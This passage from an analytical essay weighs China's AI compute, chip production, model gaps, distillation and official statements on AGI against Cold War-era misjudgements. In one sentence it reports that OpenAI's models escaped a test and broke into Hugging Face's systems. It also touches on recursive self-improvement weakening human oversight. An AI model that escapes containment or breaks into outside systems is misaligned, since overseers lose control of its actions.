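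The spending was also modest. A billion dollars over ten years is about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of what the Defense Department spent on research and development in 1981. An overestimate that leads to useful research on this scale does much less harm than one that leads to a war or an arms race.

But useful results do not show that the money went to the best use. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers, warned in 1984 that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He would have put more effort into powerful small computers, which the market was already developing. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved if it had supported networking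 instead of AI. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature, in which case better management might not have saved them.

Kahn had wanted to rebuild American computing research since 1979, two years before Japan announced its project. He thought that budget cuts had left university researchers short of money and that several technologies were ready to advance. Roland and Shiman consider it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without the Japanese scare. But the programme's most lasting benefits came largely from the parts that Kahn had good reasons to fund anyway. The scare may have been necessary to get the money, but it also encouraged DARPA to make promises it could not keep.

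### How far the comparison with Chinese AI holds

American planners could easily repeat the first mistake with China. US intelligence agencies say China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that aim is no more evidence of capability than MITI's target was. American AI companies that cite China when they ask for public money or lighter regulation have the same kind of interest Cooper had. Their warnings may still be true, but planners should ask what evidence the companies have beyond Chinese announcements.

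The comparison between the Fifth Generation and Chinese AI fails because the capabilities differ. In 1983 Japan had a plan and a new institute but no machine to test. Chinese companies already have models close to the American frontier, and anyone can download many of them, so American researchers can measure their abilities directly. Dismissing Chinese AI because the Fifth Generation failed would be the opposite of Feigenbaum's error, because it would ignore a capability that already exists.

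The technical risk also differs. Japan had staked its project on an unusual kind of computer, and it could fail while American companies succeeded with ordinary ones. Chinese and American laboratories train broadly similar models on similar kinds of chips, so either both countries are using methods that can lead to AGI or neither is. Unlike Japan at the time, China is also a military rival of the United States, so a commercial lead in AI would be harder to separate from a military one.

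In these respects China today is more like Germany as Allied scientists saw it in 1942, a capable adversary whose decision they did not know. The Allies could not read the German papers until their armies reached Strasbourg. American analysts can test a Chinese model the day it comes out, but they learn little from this about the models that Chinese laboratories withhold or about what Chinese leaders have decided to build next.

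## What counts as capability in AI and how it is measured

To build a frontier model, a developer needs compute, electricity, researchers, algorithms and data. A country that cannot count on buying chips abroad also needs factories to make them. A developer that falls behind can try to copy what others have built. China is strong in some of these areas and weak in others. Outsiders can see its position far more clearly in some areas than in others.

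### Compute

Analysts measure compute more often than anything else, because companies buy and sell chips and disclose some of the sales. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, began selling in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million chips twice as fast as the H100 count as two million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is a rough guide to useful work, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

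Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%. These figures are widely used. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives 75% for the US and 15% for China in May 2025, but these are shares of the performance of clusters, in which many chips work together. Because the measures differ, the two pairs of figures do not show that China's share fell.

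Smuggling makes any such share uncertain. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its database and estimates them separately in *Diversion and resale* (2026), using two methods. It added up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say went missing on their way to other countries, then allowed for cases that never come to light. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

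Legal purchases and domestic production had given China roughly 1.2 million more, so its total would be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts the world's stock at around 20 million, which makes China's share about 7% to 14%. Kahl's 10% falls within that range, but China would have nearly twice as much compute at the top of the range as at the bottom.

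ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.7 million by counting shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In a follow-up, another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first figure and admitted to a lot of guessing, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

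Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies might have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than three times ChinaTalk's overall total. Since 19 November 2026 the US government has required licences for large amounts of such access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Rented chips therefore count as a Chinese capability only while another government allows access to them.

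### Chip manufacture and electric power

China still makes few AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

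An analyst who looked only at processors would get a much more alarming answer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of its advanced capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of AI processors a year, but they would be of little use without memory.

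The quality of a rival's chips is harder to judge from outside than the quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Even so, Epoch AI reports that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. Official Nvidia exports to China had paused, so Huawei could lead there while making very little by world standards.

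Electric power is probably China's strongest component of AI capability. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's paper for the Asia Society, states that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Power is also fairly easy to observe. A large data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so a million 700-watt chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A power supply of that size is hard to hide, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Cheap electricity also lets China use larger numbers of less efficient chips, provided it has them.

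### Researchers, algorithms and data

Segal says that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented. Graylin makes a similar claim about where researchers were born and educated. Many of these researchers work in California. Outsiders can follow researchers through their papers and job changes, but a laboratory that stops publishing becomes much harder to follow.

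Good algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes several that Chinese companies have used to cope with scarce compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each word. With sparse attention, the model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Quantization saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

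In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to The Business Times, Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. Outsiders can test such a claim once the model is released. Before then, they can learn of a new algorithm only if someone publishes or leaks it, at which point American companies can use it too.

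Outsiders know least about training data. NVIDIA hosts a description of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, that lists the amount of text and the collection method as "Undisclosed". Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether Chinese developers have better or worse data than American ones.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Trained models are easier to assess because most leading Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights (the parameter values that training produced). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded and tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber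 tasks.

CAISI combines the results of many tests by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would rise to about 91%.

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, close to the 93% of Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. The science questions have become too easy to separate strong models. Developers can also train towards tests they can see, deliberately or not.

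Kimi K3 made the disagreement about the gap much sharper. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced the model on 16 July 2026. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot described it as the world's largest open-weight model, with performance approaching that of Anthropic's Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to match Fable until early 2027. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some now spoke of a gap of "weeks".

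British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cyber attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only a few evaluations and disabled some of the American models' safeguards, but these choices are unlikely to explain a difference of 20 flaws to none.

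*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), showed that the same model can be behind by different amounts depending on how the gap is measured. A backward-looking gap is the time since the best American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. By this measure, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives much of its weight to coding and agent tasks. It was about five months behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which covers a broader range of tests and accounts for their difficulty.

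A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. It is more useful to a planner but has to be forecast. Kimi K3 scored about 5.5 points below the estimate for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would need nearly five more months, on top of the three since Mythos Preview came out in April. The full calculation gave between eight and nine months for both Moonshot and Z.ai.

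Other estimates differ in quality as well as in size. Graylin does not explain how he reached the Asia Society figure. Epoch AI has the longest record. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) covers CAISI's earlier evaluation of another Chinese model. Ahmed gives the most recent figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), as a warning about how the gap may change.

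| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best models on its index | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Frontier models, method not given | 2–3 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, by release dates | About 6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, looking back | About 1.5 |
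| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, looking back | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai matching Mythos Preview, looking forward | 8.6–8.8 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models in future | Up to 9 |

The shortest estimates of the gap come from an unexplained figure and from an index that favours the skills Chinese companies have concentrated on. Estimates based on broader tests mostly fall between four and nine months, and in late 2026 the gap seemed more likely to grow than to shrink. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and may not launch it until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute.

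All these figures compare only models that companies have shown to outsiders. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared. If so, the gap between the laboratories was wider than the gap between their products.

### Copying what others have built

Chinese developers narrow the gap partly through distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from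 the Chinese company Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data, and Brookings also thinks it is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and a person familiar with Z.ai said this was part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. That is one anonymous account, but it suggests that at least one leading Chinese company had come to depend on American models.

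The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers learns the skills those answers display, and American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyber attacks.

A developer that relies on distillation can follow closely behind the leader but will struggle to overtake, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Evidence that China is a fast follower is therefore weak evidence that it could reach AGI first, though it does suggest that an American lead might not last long.

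Stealing a model's weights would be even quicker. The weights are a file, and a thief who copied it would have the whole model without training anything, but would still need a lot of chips to run it for millions of people.

### Calculating breakout time

Some of these components fit into a rough formula for breakout time:

breakout time = assembly time + required operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

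Assembly time runs from the decision to try until the chips are working together. The required operations are the calculations needed to train the model. Speed is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice.

Suppose a model requires 5×10²⁷ operations to train, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at 40% utilisation. A developer with 200,000 chips gets 8×10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the training run takes 62.5 million seconds, or about 723 days. The table also shows what happens with more chips or a better algorithm.

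| Chips | 5×10²⁷ operations | Half as many operations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 723 days | 362 days |
| 1,000,000 | 145 days | 72 days |

These times cover only the training run. If assembling a million chips took 180 days, breakout time would be 325 days, and halving the operations would shorten it only to 252. The formula also leaves out failed runs and the experiments that come before a successful one. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts research separately from training.

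Nobody knows how many operations AGI would require, or whether more compute would be enough without a new idea. This is far more uncertain than the number of Chinese chips. If China could somehow put 2.7 million of the chips in this example to work on one training run, 5×10²⁷ operations would take about 54 days. If AGI needed a hundred times as many operations, the same chips would take almost 15 years.

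### Why the maxim gives a blurred answer

Anyone planning against China's capabilities has to decide which chips to count, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run a factory's software. According to Brookings, Chinese policy encourages the use of AI in manufacturing, education and health care, all of which need compute.

Suppose that Chinese companies owned a million of the chips in the example and used 800,000 of them to serve customers. If they moved every chip to a single training run, the run would take 145 days instead of 723, without any new chips or data centres. Customers would lose their services, and the switch would be imperfect because chips in distant data centres are hard to use together. But China's capability would still be several times larger or smaller depending on how much disruption its leaders would accept, which is a question about intentions, as the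 speed of Soviet missile production was in the 1950s.

Model theft and better algorithms make chip counts even less reliable as a measure of capability. A country with few chips could acquire a frontier model by stealing its weights. An algorithm that halved the operations needed for a training run would shorten it as much as doubling the number of chips. Others could detect the extra chips through invoices, buildings and power lines, but the algorithm might be known only to a few researchers.

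A planner can get a clearer answer by estimating breakout time to a testable level of capability. For example, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index around 23 December 2026, and that Z.ai would do so about a week later. The forecast for Z.ai looks optimistic given the company's delays, but anyone will be able to check both dates within months. Nobody could check a forecast of Chinese AGI this way without first agreeing on a test for AGI.

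## What Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state say and do about AGI

A planner who has counted China's chips still needs to know whether the companies that own them or the government that regulates those companies will decide how to use them. The heads of several Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build AGI. But Chinese leaders rarely mention it, and most of their AI policy concerns factories, hospitals and government offices.

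The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks instead of one. An official who calls for it may mean a better chatbot or a machine as capable as a person.

### What the heads of the laboratories say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has been the most consistent about AGI. By early 2025 he had said "Our destination is AGI", a remark that ChinaTalk quoted in its debate between a believer and a sceptic. In May 2026 he told investors that open AGI research would come before commercial products, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). Two months later, what appeared to be a record of his four-hour meeting with investors leaked online. Bloomberg had not verified the posts about it, but its report, carried by Fortune (2026), stated that Liang paused his next funding round partly out of frustration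 at the leak, which suggests that the record was not a complete forgery.

In the leaked record analysed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang calls AGI the company's "main quest". He thinks the main unsolved problem is learning. Current models depend on carefully prepared training data, and he wants models that keep learning on their own, though he admits that his team does not yet know how to build them. He also expects the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while China supplies cheap AI to the world. ChinaTalk thought he did not sound like someone racing against time. Liang therefore seems to be pursuing AGI without trying to beat the Americans to it.

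Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that the company's ultimate aim was AGI, which he expected to match more than 80% of human capabilities. His reason was that AGI would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up about half of the world's output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*).

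By early 2025, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), had described the company's research as concerned with superintelligence and with an "aim to lead the world". More recently he has talked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build better AI, which then does the next round faster. Tang considers this a critical path to AGI and warns that it could make human oversight harder, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

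Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In January 2026 he, Tang and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

Other company heads disagree. Robin Li of the search company Baidu said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that China uses AI to solve practical problems of development while Americans pursue philosophical questions. His view matters because the AGI enthusiasts increasingly depend on Huawei's chips.

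The enthusiasts also have a commercial interest in promoting AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 follow-up to the ChinaTalk debate, Zilan Qian points out that Zhipu's chief executive described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public.

But Qian also found laboratories doing AGI-related work without calling it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own activity back into its training, and claimed that it had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American laboratory would probably describe both as early steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term.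 Counting mentions of AGI can therefore overstate or understate the work being done, since some companies use the word to attract money and others have no commercial reason to use it.

### What the laboratories spend

When the ChinaTalk debate appeared, the sceptic could point out that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Alibaba and Tencent had put $341 million into Zhipu, and Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI.

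Later events have weakened that argument. Terms reported in May 2026 valued DeepSeek at $45 billion before the new money. Its first outside round raised 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. The Low Down, a newsletter that published parts of the leaked transcript, reports that Liang supplied 40% of the round himself, which would be about $2.8 billion. By October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion more, with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

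Chinese companies still spend far less on AI than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI equipment, or about $17.5 billion a year. The total was more than it had invested in the previous ten years combined. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of more than $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

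According to the leaked record, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. American companies build clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could also obtain "some noncompliant chips" and was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry.

### What the state has written

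China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal in its 2017 AI plan of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This may be the source of the 2030 date that American intelligence agencies now quote. The plan's research topics included mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能. Johnson sees this as an early sign of interest in AGI, but Qian thinks that in 2017 the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI. The sceptic in the ChinaTalk debate put spending on the associated "AI megaproject" at a modest $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

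In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The believer argued that the Politburo must have meant human-level AI because everyone was talking about it at the time. The sceptic pointed to an article published about two months later in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which tied the term to the Politburo meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, without suggesting machines that could outthink people. The industry ministry then funded projects under the same heading, including data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and listed the topic alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots.

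The sceptic has the stronger argument in this exchange, but Chinese institutions had already used the term in its stronger sense. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task was to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI+", a programme to put AI into industry, science, consumer products and public services. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government wants AI integrated across 90% of the economy by 2030. American policy has no such target.

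The most important change came in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, in which the government told the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence calls for "general-purpose large models" to advance in parallel with models for particular industries. Qian argues that because the plan treats general-purpose models separately, 通用人工智能 (AGI) can no longer be dismissed as a synonym for them.

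This is good evidence that Chinese planners now mean AGI when they use the term, but they ask for little. "Explore" is a weak verb, the passage sets no deadline or budget, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, although the document mentions AI 52 times. Beijing's city government had already used the phrase in 2023, when it promised to explore "new paths toward AGI." The phrase took three years to move from city to national policy, and Qian thinks scientists and laboratories pushed it upwards.

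### The Qiushi article

In mid-November 2026, a few days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. Qiushi Online, the journal's website, later ran an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges face the global governance of AI?", 2026). In a sentence that drew foreign attention, Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that the danger could even threaten human survival.

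jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means the runaway progress that might follow once AI can improve itself, but some Chinese readers took 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The surrounding text fits either reading. The sentence ends a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing concludes that no country can handle such dangers alone, and does not call for a slowdown.

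The article was less of a break than it seemed. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the same website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (2026). Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

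Other Chinese experts took a similar position in November. Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, argued in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?") that society needs AGI, provided people can observe, trace and restrain what it does (Fan, 2026). Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How should we set boundaries for AI agents?"). Neither called for a halt to self-improvement or AGI.

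The believer in the ChinaTalk debate argued that nobody would worry about extinction without taking transformative AI seriously. That is a fair inference, so the *Qiushi* article makes it more likely that people close to the Party leadership think very powerful AI is possible. It gives a planner much less evidence about racing, because a government that expected an intelligence explosion might try to start one first or might want other countries to agree on limits.

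### The argument over what it adds up to

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the fullest case that AGI is central to Chinese strategy. He argues that Chinese leaders see frontier research and practical use as two parts of one programme, and that Western commentators are wrong to treat them as a choice. In his account, practical use brings growth and political support, while frontier research gives China control of its own technology and a path to AGI. He cites Xi's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He also lists local initiatives, such as a Shanghai notice that month that divided AGI into subfields.

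Johnson is right that a government can want both, and his claim that AGI was moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one gained support five months later, when AGI appeared in the Five-Year Plan. But much of his evidence does not mention AGI. He concludes from a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, although the officials had talked about "general large models", which the Five-Year Plan treats as distinct from AGI. None of the passages he quotes from the AI+ opinions contains the term "AGI", but he describes their contents as "AGI-adjacent" and then concludes that the leadership treats AGI as a goal. If every capable model counts as a step towards AGI, no Chinese AI policy could count as evidence against his claim.

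The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that China's AI strategy serves long-term development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, also rejected the race narrative in 2025. Some Chinese scholars describe China similarly. Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts American bets on a breakthrough with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that bring a clear return. According to Brookings, Chinese companies are running other races: to make AI cheaper, get more people using it and put it into cars, phones and robots.

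Sheehan argues that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders see AI as something that improves many industries. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is still "far and away" the technology those leaders care about most. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most observers realise. He says the companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American AI safety work.

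These experts disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they are often describing different groups. Johnson and the sceptics do disagree about the state, but Chorzempa is talking about companies, and the ChinaTalk sceptic had already conceded that some founders were ambitious. Qian best summarises the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is close or decisive.

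Qian also thinks many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, which is slower than software rewriting itself. If so, American observers who look only for a software race could misjudge what China is doing. But Chinese researchers disagree about this. Liang, for one, considers models that simulate the physical world irrelevant to higher intelligence.

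### Which of this cost anything

Most of the statements above are weak evidence of intentions because the speakers gave up nothing by making them. Wu's remarks about superintelligence required no sacrifice from Alibaba and may have pleased its shareholders. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also gave up nothing by promising that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition."

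Liang's conduct is harder to dismiss. If the reports are right, he put about $2.8 billion into his company and told prospective investors that it would neglect consumer products to work on AGI. A founder who wanted quick profits would probably have done neither. He may have invested partly to keep control of the company, but he seems to want control so that he can continue the research. Alibaba's spending is larger but is much weaker evidence of interest in AGI, because a cloud company needs new data centres whether or not it is pursuing AGI.

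The Chinese state's aims need a separate test, with more than two possibilities. Each column of the table describes a government with different aims, and each entry is a rough judgement of how likely that government would be to act as China's has.

| What has happened | Racing to reach AGI within a few years | Wants AGI eventually | Wants only useful applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders call AI strategically vital | Likely | Likely | Likely |
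| The Five-Year Plan includes AGI | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| The state finances a domestic chip industry | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| China has far less compute than the US | Forced | Forced | Forced |
| The state limits imports of Nvidia's H200 chip | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| AI chips stay scattered among small clusters | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Chatbots wait months for a licence | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

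The import limits are the most useful evidence in the table. Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, the Chinese government restricted purchases to protect its own chip makers. Turning away better chips would have been a great loss to a government that expected the next two or three years to decide the contest, while one planning for 2035 could reasonably accept slower progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later. The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and the government could lift the limits at any time.

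China's shortage of compute is not evidence of its aims, because a government racing to build AGI would face the same shortage. The same is true of most of the engineering that makes Chinese models cheap to run. Chinese writers sometimes present this necessity as a choice. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, but argues that outside pressure can free it from the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity. He may believe this, but nobody can tell what Chinese planners would prefer until they have enough chips to choose.

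The scattering of chips is a partial exception. The ChinaTalk sceptic noted that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that nobody had brought them together. The shortage limits how many clusters China could build, but it does not explain why it had not built even one. The example of slow licensing is Baidu, which demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public. The argument about scattered chips dates from early 2025 and the Baidu example is older still, so a planner should give both less weight than the import limits.

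The evidence makes it unlikely that the Chinese state was racing to reach AGI within a few years. It is much weaker evidence on whether the state wants AGI eventually or mainly wants better factories. The Five-Year Plan slightly favours the first possibility, but it only calls for exploration, which commits the state to little.

### Companies that pursue AGI under a state that does not race

Chinese companies can pursue AGI without the state's agreement because much of the work also has commercial uses. A company that wants to automate AI research needs a model that writes good software, and customers will already pay for one. A founder as rich as Liang can finance the rest himself. Officials can welcome the products without sharing the founder's reasons for building them.

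State-funded researchers have to be more careful about how they describe their work. Qian found that some state-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ programme creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, for example by presenting work on AI agents as a way to raise adoption. Academics also write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing or public administration. The government may therefore be paying for more AGI research than its leaders realise.

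The state has many ways to redirect the laboratories' work. It licenses public chatbots, decides which foreign chips companies may import, and invests directly. Several state-led funds bought into Zhipu in March 2025, and a national chip fund was due to join DeepSeek's first funding round. In July 2026 the government was considering whether to restrict foreign access to the best Chinese open models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Tang argued publicly for keeping them open. In the leaked record, Liang says the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since the Party has enormous power over a small company whether or not it pays for anything.

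The Chinese government has used its power over technology companies before. In 2013 Premier Li Keqiang praised Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, and invited him to exclusive meetings, but the government later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on the industry. The government could similarly press laboratories to slow down if it came to fear AI it could not control, or to pool their chips and researchers if it decided to race.

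If Huawei had to pool most of its best processors at one laboratory, the bigger internet companies would get fewer, and the government would find it harder to spread AI across 90% of the economy. Leaders who mainly want growth therefore have good reason not to do this. But if they changed their minds, they could start with laboratories that have already spent years working towards AGI for their own reasons, and would need much less time than a government building a programme from nothing.

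## Strategic surprise and the monitoring meant to prevent it

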